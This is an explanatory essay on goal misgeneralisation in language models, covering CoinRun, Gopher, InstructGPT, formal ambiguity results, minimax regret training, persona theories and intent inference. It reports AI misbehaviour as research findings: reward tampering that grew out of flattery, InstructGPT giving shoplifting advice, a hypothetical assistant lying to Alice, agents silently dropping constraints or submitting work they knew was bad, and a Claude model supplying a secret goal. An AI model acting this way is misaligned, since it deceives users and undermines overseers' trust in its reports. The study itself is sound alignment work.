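# Goal misgeneralisation in large language models that must infer what people want in new situations

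## What goal misgeneralisation means for a language model

Goal misgeneralisation is a machine learning failure in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though its training feedback was correct. Researchers first demonstrated it in agents that play simple video games. Such an agent has only its score to learn from, so it is not very surprising when it pursues the wrong goal.

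Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually state quite well what a person wants from a request. But in situations that differ from its training, a model could describe the user's wishes accurately and still do something else.

### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they used fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards to shape how a model behaves. This produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

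Training started from GPT-3, a pretrained model. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from a set of some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, called a reward model, learned to score answers as the contractors would. The difference between two scores represents the log odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other, so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. GPT-3 was then trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of examples. It wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed it towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had imitated the contractors.

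The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user meant, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could differ from what the user intended. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The definition of goal misgeneralisation depends heavily on the idea of "correct feedback", which is easy to establish in a video game but, for these reasons, hard to define for a language model.

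In discussions of language models, an agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as editing files or sending mail. In the older work on games, the word means the program that plays. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system saw in training and those it meets in use. For example, a model trained on innocent questions may be asked a criminal one, or an assistant trained on short tasks may be given a very long one.

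### The coin at the end of the level

The standard illustration is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced as a test bed. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels until it played them well, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

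The reward was correct, with 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward throughout training. Going right was a proxy goal, one that produces nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal during training. When the experimenters put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often.

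Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to find out which proxy the agent had learned. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of every level, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. Usually more than one goal fits an agent's behaviour, so a goal inferred from that behaviour is a hypothesis.

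In their definition, designers train an agent on a reward R, the intended objective, and then some aspect of its environment changes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward, R′. They make "capably" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues a reward function and one in which it follows a mechanical rule with no aim. If the goal-directed explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average, and the agent earns little of R, it has misgeneralised its goal.

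They computed this for a small grid world. A program that kept walking to where its target used to be was goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For a program that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation is intractable for anything large and complex, so it isn't practical for a chatbot.

### A test that works for any learning system

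Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, a paper from DeepMind, gave a looser definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. It amounts to a test in three steps, which one applies to a system in the new situation:

1. Could the system achieve the intended goal here? It counts as capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some brief fine-tuning, would get it to do the task well.
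2. Does it in fact behave, with no such tuning, in a way that achieves the intended goal? If it does, there is no failure to explain.
3. If it does not, is its behaviour consistent with some other goal? There should be a non-trivial task that it is performing close to optimally.

A system has misgeneralised its goal if its training feedback was correct and it passes the first step, fails the second and has an answer to the third. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a stricter mathematical version of the same idea.

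Shah and colleagues state that a model can meet their test without representing a goal internally or wanting to pursue one. "The agent's goal is to go right" means only that going right describes what the agent does, and does well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) focuses instead on systems that choose their behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to a favoured outcome, because such a system could keep pursuing its goal in situations quite unlike its training. It is much harder to establish that a network works this way internally than to test its behaviour. The behavioural test is therefore more useful for judging experiments, though Shah and colleagues call their notion of capability provisional, and what counts as "a little tuning" is open to dispute.

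An example in the same paper shows the purpose of the first step. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it often shared the world with an expert bot that did so. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties that it could observe. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The flipped agent shows capability misgeneralisation, which is incompetence in a new situation. Following the wrong bot is worse than incompetence, because an agent moving at random would usually have got a reward of 0 or 1, while this one got a large negative score.

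### "What's 6?"

The first language-model example came from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt about a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3. According to the prompt, the computer asks for the value of any unknown variable and gives the result once it has them all. Ten worked dialogues followed, each with exactly two unknowns. In one, the user wants q + f, and the computer asks for q and gets 1, asks for f and gets 8, and answers 9.

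Here the ten dialogues serve as training data. Gopher's parameters did not change; the model learned the task from the examples in its prompt, which is known as few-shot learning. The researchers then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it still asked a question. Given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it replied "What's 6?", and when the user typed 6, it answered 8.

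Gopher could very probably have done what the designers intended, which was to compute the result while bothering the user as little as possible, but it didn't. It produced 8 as soon as the user answered its pointless question, and it never asked about the 2, so it could evidently use a numeral without asking for its value. Its behaviour fits another goal, which is to ask the user at least one question and then answer. All ten examples also fit that goal.

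Gopher's question "What's 6?" can be described as sloppy pattern-matching by a weak model. That is compatible with DeepMind's description of it as goal misgeneralisation, because the test concerns only what the behaviour achieves. Gopher was certainly weak. In the same set of transcripts it worked out 6 + u, with u equal to −4, as −4, which is plain incompetence and has nothing to do with goals. The examples in the prompt left open whether to ask "What's 6?", but the written instruction above them settled the matter, since it was to ask about unknown variables and 6 is not one. Gopher followed a pattern from the examples instead.

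### Wrong feedback, or too little of it

Goal misgeneralisation differs from the better-known problem of specification gaming, in which the feedback itself is wrong and the system exploits the error. Ngo and colleagues describe a case of specification gaming in which people trained a simulated claw to grab a ball, rating its attempts as seen through a camera. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, where it looked like a successful grasp, and the raters rewarded it. In CoinRun, the feedback was always right but was compatible with more than one goal.

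Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the bad behaviour would have scored under the training reward. The claw would have scored well, while the agent that ran past the coin would have scored nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws the same distinction, between a flawed specification and an underspecified one.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. Developers may describe their goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalise badly even from that description. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives an example in which some language models, trained in settings that rewarded small cheats such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. The flattery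 was specification gaming, which then generalised to tampering.

The useful question can be impossible to answer for a chatbot, and InstructGPT is the classic example. Someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Plain GPT-3 responded with similar questions, including how to get away with murder. A web page might reasonably continue that way, but the response didn't answer the user. InstructGPT, which its developers had meant to be helpful, truthful and harmless, advised picking a quiet part of the store, switching the bar codes and considering bribing an employee.

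Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralisation. They thought fine-tuning might have consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which an informative answer is always right. "Give an informative answer" would then fit the training data as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm", but the two goals would call for different answers to a question about shoplifting. They still called the case only a "possible example", because Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training when the two conflicted. The contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, since that was what the developers really cared about.

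So the shoplifting advice might have earned a high score in training, in which case the feedback was wrong and the failure was specification gaming. If the contractors would have preferred a polite refusal, the feedback was sound and the model misgeneralised. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the scores for such answers were probably noisy, with some contractors liking them and others not. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided, which seems right.

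Gopher and InstructGPT are generations behind the models of late 2026, so neither example is evidence of how a current assistant would respond to the same prompts. Nor do the examples show how common the failure is, and the DeepMind paper acknowledges that many of its examples were built to produce it. They do show that the concept can apply to language models, and that applying it requires knowing a lot about how the model was trained. A cleaner case needs an experimenter who controls the rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on maths questions whose right answer was always option A, and found that many of the models learned to choose A.

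Incompetence can make goal misgeneralisation as hard to identify as doubtful feedback does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that keeps failing may simply lack the ability, so its failures reveal little about whether it was pursuing the goal. The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that plans with one component to predict outcomes and another to evaluate them. Better prediction would fix much of the system's incompetence, but if its evaluation is wrong, better prediction would make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

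### Where serving a person can go wrong

A language model has to infer a person's intention, adopt it as the goal of its behaviour, and then act on it. It can therefore fail at more steps than a game-playing agent, which never has to work out what anyone wants.

Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learns to manage Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, she would rather meet them by video call.

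If the system books a restaurant because it doesn't know that her preference has changed, it has failed to read her intention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* would class this as a mistake, which it distinguishes from misalignment. Its example of a mistake is a system that jokes about death with no way to tell that the user is at a funeral. A system can also misread an intention by taking a request literally. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) says that a stated goal doesn't match the real one if some sequence of actions would achieve everything in the statement and still not give the person what they wanted. An agent that follows such a sequence has competently done what it was told, but has misread what the person wanted.

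Now suppose the system has every sign of Alice's preference, and could report it on request, but steers her to the restaurant anyway. In the DeepMind version, she asks for a video call, and the system falsely tells her that a vaccinated person cannot catch COVID. It understands what Alice wants but has not adopted that as its goal, and it uses its skill to pursue restaurant meetings instead. Real agents do milder things of this sort. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a study of when agents ask for help, used an AI judge to sort more than 3,600 failed runs. In one of these runs, GPT 5.4 had to find mentorship badges in a database, but it dropped the word "mentorship" without saying so and searched for any badge.

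The system may also decide on the video call but never send the invitation. Systems can fail to act on an intention in quite different ways. Some of the agents in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* explored a database until they ran out of steps, without ever running the query that would have answered the question. Others, according to the judge, recognised that their output was bad and submitted it anyway.

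A model that fails to adopt a person's intention is misgeneralising its goal in the strict sense, provided the training feedback was correct. A model that misreads the intention usually is not, because it lacked the information or the skill to read it correctly. The exception is a model that could have read the person correctly with slightly better prompting but instead applied a habit from training, which is one way to describe Gopher. If an agent fails to act on the intention because it stalls, it is incompetent, but if it competently produces work that only looks finished, it may well be pursuing a different goal.

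The behavioural test cannot distinguish a goal the model never adopted from one it adopted but failed to act on, because both lead to the same action. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning. For example, Mishra and colleagues found models that worked out the correct number and then selected option A, which did not contain it. Such evidence is suggestive at best, because written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

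Goal misgeneralisation requires the training feedback to have been correct, which outsiders can rarely check. Companies seldom publish what their fine-tuning rewarded, so a study of a commercial model can show that it understood the task, had the ability and did something else, but not that the feedback was correct. An agent that hands in work it has marked as bad may have learned to do so from an automatic grader that kept accepting bad work, which would be specification gaming. The same uncertainty applies to most incidents in which deployed agents overstep what their users permitted. Such cases resemble goal misgeneralisation, but outsiders can't confirm that without the training record.

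## Why training data leave the goal undetermined

A complete training record would not be enough to determine which goal a model has learned, even if all the feedback in it was correct. The feedback covers a finite number of cases, and more than one goal will usually fit all of them.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score. If two settings of the parameters give the same output on every training case, they earn the same score, so the scoring does not favour either one. The two settings may still give different outputs on a case outside the training data, where the model's behaviour depends on which setting training happened to reach.

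*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates this with a model trained to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every label right. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it, and both would earn a perfect score on those examples. But if code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, a model that predicts correctness would answer "incorrect", while one that predicts the engineer's label would answer "correct".

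The problem also arises in plain text prediction. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a philosophical paper on what language models learn from text, gives the example of words that always occur together in the same order. The text then provides no evidence about which of those words makes the difference to what follows.

### Ambiguity between two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formally defines when training leaves the goal undetermined. Let U be the training objective, Ũ some other goal, and S the set of distributions, or mixes of situations, available for training. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every distribution σ in S, exactly the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are best for U and Ũ.

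Ambiguity is harmless if the two goals also agree everywhere else. The paper therefore adds that Ũ "substantially diverges" from U if, on some distribution, every optimal policy for Ũ performs very badly under U.

Its Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may output any agent that performs optimally on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may output an agent that misgeneralises its goal. An agent that does whatever is best for Ũ in all circumstances is also optimal for U on S, because the best policies for the two goals are the same there, so the method may output it. The distribution on which the goals diverge must lie outside S, and there the agent competently pursues Ũ and does very badly on U.

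The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. It also assumes a training method with no bias towards any of the agents that perform perfectly in training, whereas real methods are biased towards some of them. And no real language model performs optimally, even on its training data.

The paper then applies the lemma to honesty. Suppose the evaluator of a model's answers, whether a person or a program, makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer its evaluator would believe. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training and they follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because reproducing the mistakes scores better than honesty. This failure is specification gaming, since the feedback itself is wrong. Random mistakes need not have this effect,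 because a model cannot learn to predict them.

### When a few training cases separate the goals

Strict ambiguity requires that no training case separates the two goals, but a large training set will probably contain a few that do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls this more realistic situation a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift.

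One way to sort situations is by what happens to an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. In a non-distinguishing situation, any such agent also does as well as possible on the true goal. In a distinguishing situation, it may fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of later use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

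In a hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant on 10,000 requests. The intended goal is to do what the user means, and the proxy goal is to do what the words literally say. The two goals call for different actions in 100 of these requests. Once the assistant is on sale, people word their requests more loosely, and the goals call for different actions in 60% of them. A model that follows the proxy perfectly therefore errs on 1% of the training requests and 60% of the later ones.

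A second model might pursue the intended goal but make random errors on 1% of requests. Both models score 99% in training. Both would also score about 99% on new requests of the same kind, so the usual practice of testing on held-out data would not reveal the difference. In use, the first model gets 40% of requests right, while the second still gets 99%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. With every score on a scale from 0 to 1, a proxy follower loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops short of perfection, say within ε of the best possible score. If α is no larger than ε, a perfect proxy follower is an acceptable result of training, and in later use it can lose more than βC on average. In the invented example, a company that accepts 98% would accept the proxy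 follower, but one that requires 99.5% would reject it.

### How a learner chooses between solutions

When several solutions fit the training data, something other than the data must determine which one the model learns. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) defines inductive bias as the set of assumptions that a learning algorithm uses to generalise from limited examples. The best-studied inductive bias of neural networks is a preference for simple functions.

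Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine having to store the labels of a training set in as few bits as possible. One can first store a rule that predicts the labels and then store whatever the rule fails to predict. For a rule p and N training examples, the cost that matters is

L(p) + N × D(p)

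where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the rule wastes by predicting imperfectly. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

In a hypothetical case, a crude shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits for each example, while a sounder rule takes 700 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The shortcut uses fewer bits in total for fewer than 5,000 examples, and the sounder rule uses fewer beyond that.

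Marty and colleagues tested the compression theory on pictures of handwritten digits. The networks had to say whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, but the digit's colour also partly predicted the answer, as did a watermark that identified the picture's source. With more data, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted, moving from the easy colour shortcut to the digit's shape. But the theory also predicts that beyond a certain amount of data, memorising the watermarks becomes worthwhile, and the learner then fails on pictures from a new source.

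If training is strictly ambiguous, both goals predict the training data equally well, so D in the formula is the same for both and N makes no difference. A developer could collect ten times as much data of the same kind without changing which goal the learner prefers. That preference would depend only on how complex each goal is to describe, which developers do not know how to measure for a language model.

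Simplicity sometimes favours the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues point out that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", which could help explain why InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. But in the shoplifting example, the simpler goal, "give an informative answer", would be the wrong one. Theory also does not guarantee that simple solutions generalise well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a survey of explanations for why neural networks generalise, finds that most appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the training data perfectly, but that none includes a proof connecting this kind of simplicity to generalisation.

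Language offers especially many candidates. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a model can often predict the same piece of text from a memorised phrase, a sentence template, the style or the topic, and argues that it will rely on whichever is easiest. The paper proposes showing the model the harder examples more often.

### Training against the worst case

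Minimax regret training also changes the mix of examples, but it does so according to the agent's current regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mix of situations. In minimax regret training, a second program, called the adversary, keeps choosing the situations where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that maximum regret low. An agent that follows a proxy goal has high regret in exactly the situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions, so the adversary chooses those situations more and more often until following the proxy no longer earns high scores.

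In theory this solves the problem. An ideal policy has no regret in any situation, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mix of situations the adversary could choose. The mix the agent meets in use is one of those, so its regret there is also at most ε, however rare the separating cases were in the original training data.

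Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in three small grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In one, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy is to collect keys, even ones it doesn't need. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that separate the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried training without any.

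With ordinary training, the mice followed the proxy until mazes that separate it from the intended goal made up about 10% of the training mix in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, mice trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when these mazes made up 1% of the mix, and some methods needed fewer. The best combination used an adversary that could also edit mazes and an exact calculation of the highest possible score, and it was robust in all three worlds at every share of these mazes above zero.

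That exact calculation is possible only because the mazes are simple. When the same adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the mouse had ever achieved, training with it did worse than ordinary training in the key world. Chests are scarce in that world's separating mazes, so the mouse seldom achieved a high score, which made the adversary's estimates misleading. When training contained no separating mazes, the adversary had none to amplify unless its edits could create some.

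These weaknesses are much more serious for language models. The theory assumes that developers can train in the situations that separate the goals once they find them, and that the reward favours the true goal there. A program can compute the shortest route to the cheese, but nobody can compute the best reply to a request for career advice, and a reward model might score a flattering reply above a better one.

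Researchers have nevertheless adapted the idea to language models to improve the models' skills. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) generated several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and estimated regret as the gap between the highest score and the average or lowest one. They then wrote variations on the prompts with the largest gaps and trained on those. A 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another.

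In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model wrote training environments as computer programs and learned to solve them. It also wrote a hint for each environment, and the researchers estimated regret as the difference between the model's scores with and without the hint. Their 30-billion-parameter model beat the strongest baseline with fixed environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight benchmarks in maths, science, code and reasoning.

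Benchmark gains like these show that the method scales, but not that it steers a model towards the intended goal. Both estimates of regret can also miss a failure to pursue that goal. If all the responses that Ye and colleagues' model generates flatter the user, the gap between them gives no information about the missing frank answer. If the reward model scores flattery highly, training will reinforce it. In SPADE, the model writes the code that computes its own reward, so a mistaken idea of the task could affect both the test and the answer. The maze results are good evidence that searching for separating cases works when the reward is reliable, but nobody has yet shown that the reward for language models is reliable enough in the cases that matter.

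### Does human text favour the intended goal?

A language model begins fine-tuning with many human concepts learned in pretraining, whereas the mouse starts out knowing nothing about cheese or corners. Some researchers think these concepts make the model more likely to learn the intended goal.

Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that training will produce a tangle of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured genetic fitness but produced humans who care about other things. Carlsmith objects that selection could never have made humans care directly about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models, by contrast, learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in their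 development. He grants that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

*Alignment By Default* gives a reason to expect networks to learn such concepts. A "natural abstraction" is a summary of the information about something that remains relevant far away from it. A system with limited capacity cannot track every detail, so if it predicts well, it probably relies on such summaries. If "what this person wants" is one of them, a model of human text should contain it, and fine-tuning would only have to connect it to behaviour. But it is far from obvious that human values are natural abstractions. The things people value, such as a friend's safety, might be natural abstractions even if the way people weigh them against each other is not.

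The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* accepts this as a point of logic but calls it misleading about the systems developers are building.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a model can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal. The optimisation algorithm selects for low training loss and for whatever its inductive biases favour, whether or not the resulting goal is desirable. Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. For example, if human raters regularly reward answers based on their own false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward better than being truthful does.

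Human text also teaches a model many goals besides helping the user. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The three Anthropic researchers gave one of the company's pretrained Claude models the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to represent rivalry as well as helpfulness.

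Marks and colleagues think that training is biased towards reusing these characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. That supports Carlsmith's expectation of fairly human motives, but human motives vary widely, and characters in stories about AI have some bad ones too. When the researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They found it extremely implausible that anything in its later training had encouraged this. Because the prompt invited a secret goal, the example shows only that the pretraining text made one available. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further and describes the usual assistant as a random mix of characters inherited from pretraining. To fix this, it proposes inserting reflections by a single,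 well-defined character throughout the pretraining text.

An unintended goal might not belong to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains its assistant to keep users engaged. The model could learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that aim. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that training only selects among characters the model already has. Models fine-tuned on stories picked up arbitrary quirks from the characters in those stories, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger.

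The compression formula helps show how much each side has established, though applying it to a language model's goals stretches a theory that Marty and colleagues tested on coloured digits. Pretraining should shorten the description of any goal that human concepts can express. "Do what the user wants" then has a short description, while an alien goal still needs a long one, and to that extent Carlsmith is right. But "say what the user will like" and "answer as a typical writer would" also have short descriptions. Pretraining probably rules out many strange goals without settling the choice among familiar ones.

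Carlsmith fairly complains that people who treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard seldom treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. But good behaviour is evidence against a rival goal only if that goal would have led to different behaviour. InstructGPT follows instructions in French, which is evidence against the goal of following instructions only in English, but not against the goal of pleasing whoever is asking, because a model with that goal would follow French instructions too.

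The two views make different predictions. If pretraining favours the intended goal, a few examples that distinguish it from other goals should be enough for a model to learn it, models that understand people better should need even fewer, and the remaining errors should be scattered. If pretraining only supplies many goals, errors should cluster where the user's interests conflict with the user's approval. Better understanding of people would not remove these errors and might make them worse, because it also helps a model predict what people like to hear. The choice of goal should also depend on what the pretraining text contains. Marks and colleagues cite one experiment that supports this last prediction, in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

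Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange and will stay that way. He still hopes that models will follow instructions and refuse dangerous options in the situations they actually face. This is a less demanding standard than having exactly the right goal or behaving well in every possible situation. A model with a proxy goal could meet it, provided that the model never faces a situation in which the proxy leads to serious harm.

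## How models work out what a person wants

A model that has learned to do what the user wants still has to work out what that is. The request alone is rarely enough, because people who want different things often use the same words.

### A request as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how to combine a person's words with the situation:

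P(goal | words, context) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal | context)

The left side is the probability that the person has a certain goal, given what they said and where they said it. On the right, the likelihood, P(words | goal), is the probability that someone with that goal would use those words. The prior, P(goal | context), is the probability of that goal in that setting before the person spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One computes the product for every possible goal and divides each product by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

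In an invented example, someone tells an assistant with access to their files, "Clean up this folder." A person who wants the files sorted would say this with probability 0.5, and a person who wants them deleted would say it with probability 0.8. Most people want deletion if the folder holds temporary files, but almost nobody wants it if the folder is a legal archive.

| Folder | Prior for sorting | Prior for deletion | Sorting: 0.5 × prior | Deletion: 0.8 × prior | Probability of deletion |
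|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch folder | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 79% |
| Legal archive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.016 | 3% |

In both folders, someone who wants deletion is 1.6 times as likely to use these words as someone who wants sorting. In the archive, that ratio would have to be 49 for deletion to be as likely as sorting. "Delete everything in here" might be explicit enough.

Now suppose a company trained the assistant only on scratch folders. The feedback was correct every time, and the assistant learned that "clean up" usually means "delete". If it carries its prior of 0.7 into the legal archive, it will assign deletion a probability of 79% when the correct figure is 3%. It will be confident in the wrong interpretation and unable to detect the error from the wording of the request.

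The error would count as goal misgeneralisation only if the assistant had enough information to interpret the request correctly, for instance if the file names made it obvious that the folder was an archive.

The formula is a standard for judging a language model's conclusions, and the model need not do the calculation internally. The formula separates knowledge of how people talk from knowledge of what they tend to want in a particular place. Whether 79% would justify deleting anything also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which affects when a model should ask.

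### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A real system would have to learn its likelihoods from people's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to reveal what an imperfectly rational person wants.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), meaning what the person does in each situation. For any reward function at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Three absurd explanations therefore always fit:

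- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do precisely each thing they do.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

More generally, if a sensible explanation fits a person's behaviour, so does one in which the person has the opposite wants and plans in the opposite way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Her hand beats his unless he holds two particular tens, and she calls. Two wishes that are exact opposites in this hand could each explain her call. Alice may want the money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the tens.

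Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits generates the behaviour when run, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The three absurd explanations add only a few lines of code to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The mirror image adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so simplicity cannot rule it out either.

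The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the strength of every bias. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this difference in length but don't prove it, and their result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. But the proof that any reward function fits the behaviour doesn't depend on either assumption.

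Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem entirely. Speech is also behaviour, and learning from it requires an assumption about how people's words relate to their wishes. The likelihood in Bayes' rule is such an assumption.

### Assumptions that help

The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann rational", meaning that the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. An action worth one unit more is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. InstructGPT's reward model is based on the same assumption about the contractors' rankings.

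This assumption accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people generally do. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for short-term pleasures, might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

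"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) describes an attempt to learn the planner, meaning the way a person turns goals into actions, from the behaviour of simulated people with various biases who moved around a small grid. Assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks helps, but it does not rule out the mirror image, a person who wants the opposite and plans so badly that they act the same way. The method therefore adds one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could then give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network used as a planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the gain from learning.

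If an observer knows about a person's bias, the bias can reveal more about what the person wants than rational behaviour would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beside a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the observer can't infer their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

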